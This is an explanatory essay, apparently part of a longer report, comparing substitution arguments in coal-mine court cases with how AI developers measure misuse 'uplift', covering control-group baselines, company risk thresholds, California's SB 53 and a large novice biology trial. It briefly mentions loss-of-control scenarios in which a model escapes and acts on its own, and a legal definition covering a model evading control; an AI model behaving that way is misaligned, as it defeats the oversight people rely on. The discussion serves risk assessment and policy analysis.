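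### The Whitehaven mine

Three months after *Finch*, the English High Court considered a proposed coal mine at Whitehaven, in north-west England. West Cumbria Mining planned to extract over 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking by 2049. *Successful Challenge to Cumbria Coal Mine*, by Richard Buxton Solicitors, which represented one of the claimants, puts the output at about 2.8 million tonnes a year, close to that of the mine in the example.

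The company claimed that steelworks in Britain and Europe would buy its coal instead of more expensive American coal, and that American mines would then leave a roughly equal amount in the ground. The government accepted that the mine would have a "broadly neutral" effect on emissions and approved it in December 2022. Friends of the Earth and a local charity, South Lakeland Action on Climate Change, challenged the approval.

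Michael Grubb, a professor who gave evidence for the charity, estimated that burning the coal would release 220 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. The company expected to cut the mine's own emissions to 1.85 million tonnes. Even if 99% of the coal replaced other coal, burning the remaining 1% would add 2.2 million tonnes, more than the mine's own emissions. If only 90% did, burning the rest would add 22 million tonnes. Grubb also calculated that if more than 1.1% of the coal did not replace American coal, the extra emissions would exceed those avoided by shipping the coal a shorter distance.

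The company objected that American mines release more greenhouse gases than Whitehaven would. Its consultants later calculated that the mine would reduce global emissions unless at least 8% of its coal failed to replace American coal. Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, noted that nobody appeared to have shown this figure to the inquiry or the minister. The calculation still relied on the assumption that about 55 million tonnes of American coal would stay in the ground until 2049 simply because Whitehaven's was cheaper.

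The evidence about Asia made that hard to believe. The company's first expert had written in 2020 that American mines had no proven market there for the coal they would no longer sell in Europe. By the 2021 inquiry the company no longer relied on him, and its new consultants, Wood Mackenzie, reported that China was buying more of this type of coal and that the wider Asian market would grow. Friends of the Earth also pointed out that the company planned to sell to Asia if European demand disappeared, but assumed that its American competitors could not.

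The company relied on the fact that many American mines are "swing suppliers", which cut production when demand falls. But these mines also raise production when demand rises, so they could lose European customers and still mine the coal for new Asian orders.

The planning inspector and the minister found potential for "a significant degree of substitution", which is less than full substitution, but still concluded that emissions would be about the same with or without the mine. The minister held that this was true "regardless of whether there is perfect substitution or not". He reasoned that the mine would not increase demand for steel, so the total amount of coal burned would hardly change. Holgate found this reasoning inconsistent and held that the minister had failed to deal with the Asian demand.

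The company's economic argument had some merit. Its expert argued that cheaper coal would barely affect the price of steel, and if he was right, steelmakers would buy almost the same amount of coal whatever its price. If a 1% change in price changed other mines' output by 1% but buyers' purchases by only 0.05%, substitution would be about 95%, and the 5% of Whitehaven's coal that did not replace other coal would release 11 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. By Grubb's threshold the mine would increase global emissions, but by the company's it would slightly reduce them. An authority would therefore need good estimates of both the substitution share and the emissions from American mines, and the minister had no estimate of the share.

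### Who has to prove substitution

In court, the company argued that if the mine caused no net increase in emissions, burning its coal was not a "significant effect" and needed no assessment. Holgate replied that this "proves too much", because it would let a developer avoid assessing both the burning of its coal and the substitution that supposedly cancelled it out.

He separated two chains of cause and effect. In the first, the company extracts coal and steelworks burn it, which he considered inevitable. In the second, cheaper coal reaches Europe, American mines lose customers and some of their coal stays in the ground, which he treated as a prediction about the market. The developer has to assess the emissions from the first chain in full. It can then subtract any reduction from the second that it can justify. In the example, the report would have to give both the 7.2 million tonnes of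 CO₂ and the net 2.9 million, with evidence for the 60%.

Planning inquiries in England have no formal burden of proof, but the judge held that a developer who relies on substitution must produce the evidence in its environmental report. The company had to show that its coal would replace American coal almost completely and that nobody else would buy the American coal. Its report contained evidence of neither, and the judge described the claim of no net increase as "essentially a matter of assertion". The public was entitled to comment on the company's evidence and did not have to produce the key parts of it.

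In the Wyoming case, the environmental groups formally bore the burden of proof, and the court was supposed to defer to the Bureau. The groups had submitted no data against the substitution theory during the consultation, but they still won because the Bureau had no data to support it. Under both systems, then, whoever relied on substitution needed evidence for it.

The High Court upheld the challenge to the Whitehaven approval. The government had already agreed in July 2024 that the court should quash the approval, leaving the company to defend it alone. The judge stressed that he was deciding whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the mine was a good idea, so a new application with a proper market study could in principle have succeeded.

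### A refusal in New South Wales

In Australia, Gloucester Resources wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine in a New South Wales valley and produce 21 million tonnes over 16 years, according to ELAW's *Gloucester Resources Limited v. Minister for Planning*. A planning commission refused consent, and the company appealed. The judge, Preston (2019), dismissed the appeal and refused consent himself in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*.

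The mine's main problem was that it did not fit with other uses of the valley, but the judge also considered its emissions. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), expert evidence on coal demand and other matters allowed him to dismiss the argument that others would supply the coal anyway. He was also unpersuaded that refusing the mine would only move emissions to another country, or that other projects might offset its emissions, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*.

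He went further than the English and American rulings in holding that a hypothetical mine elsewhere, which might cause the same unacceptable harm, was no reason to approve a definite mine that would certainly cause it. Better market data would not fully answer this point, because it concerns whether the harm is acceptable, not how much the mine adds. This position is defensible for a judge who has already found the harm unacceptable, but it does not help an authority work out what refusal would achieve. The case is also weak evidence of what would happen to a mine whose only drawback was its emissions, because this mine had several other serious problems.

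The judgment influenced later decisions. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reports that the state's planning commission rejected another large mine, at Bylong, in September 2019 on similar climate grounds.

### Cases that favour developers

An Irish developer succeeded with a related argument in 2022. A planned cheese factory in Kilkenny would use 450 million litres of milk a year, about 4.5% of Ireland's supply. The National Trust for Ireland argued that the EIA should cover emissions from the cows, but the Irish Supreme Court disagreed. The planning authority had found that the milk would come from existing sources and that farmers would produce it anyway.

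West Cumbria Mining cited this case, but Holgate distinguished it because the Irish authority had made a clear finding on the facts, while no one had found that American coal would inevitably stay in the ground. The Irish objectors had also suggested that the factory might encourage farmers to produce more milk. In *Finch*, the UK Supreme Court agreed that the Irish authority did not need to assess this, because the evidence for it was speculative. An economist would expect such a large new buyer to raise milk production somewhat. But an authority has to assess an effect only if there is enough evidence that it is likely, so objectors as well as developers can lose because their market evidence is weak.

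US law has since become more favourable to developers. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that regulators approving an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining it might encourage, because those were separate projects. The court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what to study, and said a flawed report does not necessarily invalidate an approval if there is no reason to think a better one would have changed the decision.

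The railway ruling does not directly overturn the Wyoming case, because the Wyoming leases were for the coal itself. A court could still reject an assumption that had no data behind it, but environmental groups would probably find it harder to win, and even harder to stop a mine.

### The economists' case for net accounting

Economists have good reason to object if an authority considers only the total emissions from a mine's coal. An authority that refused the mine in the example expecting to save 7.2 million tonnes of CO₂ a year would save only 2.9 million at 60% substitution. That difference matters to a government weighing the saving against lost jobs, or deciding whether to focus on closing mines or replacing blast furnaces. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2018) made this point about limiting oil production in California, arguing that an analyst has to estimate how much oil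 or other energy from elsewhere would fill the gap.

The same economics counts against full substitution. Other producers will not supply more unless the price rises at least a little, and the higher price makes consumers buy less. The economist Severin Borenstein, quoted in another SEI article on Californian oil, wrote that "the replacement ratio is almost certainly less than one-for-one". The *Production Gap Report* (2019), by the UN Environment Programme and several research institutes, cites estimates that each barrel of oil left in the ground reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run, which implies substitution of 40% to 80%. Coal may differ, especially coal used in steelmaking, but the estimates show that the example's 60% is plausible for a fuel.

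Net accounting also treats projects consistently. Authorities credit wind farms with reducing emissions, a benefit that depends on how much fossil fuel generation they displace. West Cumbria Mining argued that its mine deserved similar treatment. Holgate answered that producing green energy is an intrinsic feature of a wind farm, so the connection between the two is beyond doubt. This is true of the electricity but less obviously of the emissions avoided, which depend on how other power stations respond. A better reason to treat wind farms and mines differently is that the evidence for displacement may be much stronger in one market than in the other.

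The most useful report would give the mine's total emissions, a range for the substitution share and the net emissions across that range. If the share could plausibly be between 40% and 80%, the mine in the example would add between 1.4 and 4.3 million tonnes of CO₂ a year. An authority could then see that refusing the mine would avoid only part of the 7.2 million tonnes and that approving it would still increase emissions.

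### From coal to AI models

Some of these tests also apply to the misuse of AI models. A company that argues people would use another model anyway should first estimate the harm they could do with its own model, then produce evidence of how many of them would get equivalent help elsewhere. The price calculation does not apply, because copying a model costs almost nothing. Cheap coal can keep other coal in the ground, but releasing a model leaves rival models available to everyone. How far criminals would substitute one model for another depends on whether they know about the alternative and can switch to it, as GovAI's conditions reflect.

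## Uplift trials and the choice of control group

In an uplift trial, researchers estimate how much a model would help criminals by giving volunteers a task that stands in for part of a crime, such as growing a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. They randomly assign some volunteers to use the model and the rest to a control group that works without it. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. The control group is the trial's baseline, so the result depends on what the researchers let that group use.

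### One model and two results

Suppose 6% of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with only the internet, 10% with the internet and last year's best model, and 11% with the internet and a new model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points if the control group has only the internet, and 1 point if the control group also has last year's model.

The choice also determines how many volunteers a trial needs. If the true success rates are those in the example, these group sizes give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

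| Control group | Succeed in the control group | Succeed with the new model | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6% | 11% | 5 points | about 480 |
| Internet and last year's model | 10% | 11% | 1 point | about 14,700 |

A trial with 200 people in each group would usually find no significant difference between the two models, even though the new one is better. A developer that took that result as proof of no added risk would make the same mistake as one that relied on a very small benchmark.

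A developer could also describe the first result as an 83% increase and the second as a 10% increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) named the two kinds of control in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

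A review of AI developers' safety policies found that the companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. Microsoft's policy, for example, counts open-weight models among the existing tools with which it compares a new model. Amazon's gives internet search as its example of an existing tool, so it is unclear whether other companies' models count. An industry report by the Frontier Model Forum leaves the same question open. It describes safety frameworks as especially valuable for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

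Alaga and Chen are mainly concerned that developers may move towards post-AI baselines. Suppose a company will add strong safeguards once a model gives novices an uplift of 4 percentage points. Without AI, 6% of novices succeed, and with five successive models 7%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 11% do. The fourth model reaches the threshold if the control group has only the internet. But if each model is compared with the best one already available, it adds only one point, so the company never adds the safeguards. Repeated comparison allows the same drift with medical devices, except that here the successive models may come from different companies.

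They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation would take one sentence in a company's policy. The last is much harder, because no company controls the total, and companies that measure from different baselines cannot add up their results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge risk before and after safeguards against preset criteria and a stable baseline.

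The terms "pre-AI" and "post-AI" combine the choice of whether the baseline includes AI models with the choice of whether it has a fixed date or moves with time. Companies and legislators have combined these choices in different ways.

### The baselines in actual definitions

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the 2021 tools include search engines, textbooks and instructional videos but no capable chatbot. Because the baseline is fixed, a competitor's release in 2026 cannot make the uplift from an OpenAI model look smaller.

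This wording still seems to apply. OpenAI repeated it in May 2026 in the framework it wrote for the EU Code and Californian law, and does not appear to have replaced the 2025 document since.

Other parts of OpenAI's policies use different baselines. The AI self-improvement threshold compares a model's effect with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, when they already had AI tools. The cybersecurity threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", and the lowest biological tier in the May 2026 framework covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". Neither baseline has a date. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above their results, so a model could seem to add little compared with a search engine that already contains a similar model.

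A clear baseline does not determine how much uplift is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the example, the new model raises success from 6% to 11%, and the company cannot tell from the word "meaningful" whether that increase is enough to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set its threshold for misuse against "non-AI baselines" such as search engines and textbooks. From October 2024 the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties, and the sentence defining it included no baseline. The threshold for AI research did have a baseline, since it applied if AI progress sped up to twice its average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. These wordings predate Anthropic's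 rewrite of the policy in February 2026.

California's law excludes AI from its baseline but sets no date for that baseline. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

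The unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model". Because of the second phrase, a company cannot leave dangerous instructions out of its assessment when the only other source is another company's chatbot.

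However, this baseline grows as more material is published online. If someone posted the first chatbot's instructions on a public forum, the second company could argue that the forum was now the source. A regulator could reply that the instructions still came from a model, but the law does not settle which of them would be right. The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not cover help with working out why an experiment failed, or a cyberattack that a model carries out itself. A plan that a model assembled from facts scattered across fifty papers should not qualify either, because the public sources do not contain it in a similar form.

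METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, gives the frontier models of early 2024 as an example of a threshold. This baseline includes AI but stays fixed over time.

| | Baseline excludes AI models | Baseline includes AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | OpenAI's biological threshold (2021) | METR's template (early 2024); OpenAI's self-improvement threshold (2024) |
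| Moves with time | SB 53's exclusion for public information | The EU Code's security exemption; company clauses about competitors |

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the volunteers the procedures, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

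The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI summaries on search pages, email and messaging. The other 77 had the same resources and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

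Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, similar to the 5-point uplift in the example.

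Other results suggest that the models gave some help:

- **Growing cells.** In this task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress.** A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
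- **Combined estimate.** A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the effect on a typical task at 1.4 times the control group's success rate, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished.

The models were least useful where mistakes were hard for a novice to spot. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Volunteers with models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

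Hong and colleagues' control group is close to a pre-AI baseline, and the trial had no group limited to an older model. GPT-5 came out in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last, and volunteers with AI access could use both. The trial therefore can't show what GPT-5 added beyond earlier models. The researchers also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, specialised biology tools and more experienced users might do better.

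### Developers' own tests

According to Hong and colleagues, most other public studies ask volunteers to write a plan or find information, and the few that involve hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or tested only short tasks. Developers' trials tend to have these limits too.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. Volunteers who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 users scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group, but only 1.5 times as high as Sonnet 4 users. Anthropic used the comparison with the control group to judge whether Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold. The groups were small, and a good written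 plan is weak evidence that a novice could carry it out, as the Cambridge trial suggests.

Some recent tests have no control group because they have no volunteers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three from OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models. In the first, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics so that it cannot have learned the answers. In the second, it devises new methods for computational biology, and in the third, it works through a simulated laboratory procedure on three harmless organisms. Such tests avoid the difficulty of recruiting novices and are a reasonable way to track a model that may soon do much of the work itself. But they measure ability rather than uplift, so the company still has to estimate what criminals could achieve without the model.

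### The case for each baseline

A fixed baseline shows the total change in uplift over time. If OpenAI measures uplift against 2021 tools every year, an increase from 5 points to 9 means that its models help novices more than they did. Another company's release of a dangerous model cannot lower the figure.

The drawback is that a fixed threshold stops distinguishing between models. Once cheap open-weight models give novices 9 points of uplift over 2021, every new model of similar ability will cross a 4-point threshold, even one that makes no practical difference to a criminal. The figure would correctly show that AI had made the world more dangerous, but it would not show what withholding the new model would achieve.

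A current baseline isolates the effect of the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models. However, it finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, and that a comparison at release does not show how much harm could follow later.

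A current baseline can also be easier to use. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace when nobody can establish the correct answers needed to assess each one separately. Williams and colleagues likewise consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Uplift trials are a partial exception. Ranking two models on a benchmark takes little effort, but detecting a 1-point difference between two groups of people takes about thirty times as many volunteers as detecting a 5-point difference.

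*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models could be valuable for judging a single release, although biological and cyber trials usually compare with internet search. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk from AI grow exponentially. It objects most strongly to developers justifying each open-weight release by comparison with their previous one.

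*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether a current baseline should include the company's own earlier systems or only those of competitors, and whether it should count models that competitors are expected to release. Counting expected models would be a mistake. Each company could then justify a reckless release by predicting that others would be reckless, and acting on that prediction would make it more likely to come true.

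A trial with three groups would produce both figures. With the success rates in the example, the new model would add 5 points over the internet alone and 1 point over last year's model. With a realistic number of volunteers, the second figure would be very uncertain, so the developer should publish its range. A result of "1 point, but possibly as many as 7" would be much more informative to the public than "no significant difference".

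Neither figure would help with loss-of-control scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these have no baseline in the ordinary sense. If the danger is that a model escapes and acts on its own, there is no human task to repeat without the model.

### Control groups that already use AI

Control groups that don't use AI are becoming harder to find. In the Cambridge trial, the researchers supplied laptops and phones, blocked AI on the devices and the network, and forbade volunteers to study the tasks outside the sessions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

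More widespread cheating would make models look safer than they are. Suppose 20% of the control group in the example secretly used the new model and did as well as the group allowed to use it. The control group's success rate would rise from 6% to 7% (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11), and the measured uplift would fall from 5 percentage points to 4. Trials that let volunteers work at home would be especially vulnerable, because the researchers could not see what other tools they were using.

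Blocking AI completely does not recreate a 2021 control group either, because the volunteers have changed. People who have relied on chatbots since school may be worse at searching through scientific papers than students were in 2021. The control group would then do worse than a true 2021 group, and the trial would overstate uplift. Volunteers may also have learned some biology from chatbots before the trial, which would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

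The internet has also changed. Researchers can switch off the AI summaries on a search page, but they cannot remove the articles that people have written with AI since 2022. They could give the control group archived copies of websites from 2021, but an archive would lack much of the video that both groups in Cambridge found very useful.

Volunteers also know which group they are in. People who are used to AI may get discouraged when they have to work without it, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. In the Cambridge trial, the control group became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so disappointment probably did not distort that trial much. It may distort trials more when the volunteers have never studied without AI.

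A post-AI control group is much easier to arrange, because the researchers can let participants use whatever they normally use. It also represents a criminal in 2026 more realistically. But participants' tools will vary from person to person and year to year. To make the results comparable, the researchers would have to choose one existing model for the whole control group and keep using it in later trials.

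Researchers can also estimate the pre-AI baseline without a control group. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies on the frequency of comparable past events, detailed case studies and expert judgement. This works better for cyberattacks, which have a long record, than for biological attacks, which are rare.

The Cambridge control group may provide one of the last good measurements of how well novices can do laboratory work with only the internet to help them. Only five of its 76 participants succeeded, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 15%. If developers want to keep a fixed baseline, they should fund a larger control group soon, using tasks that later trials can repeat.
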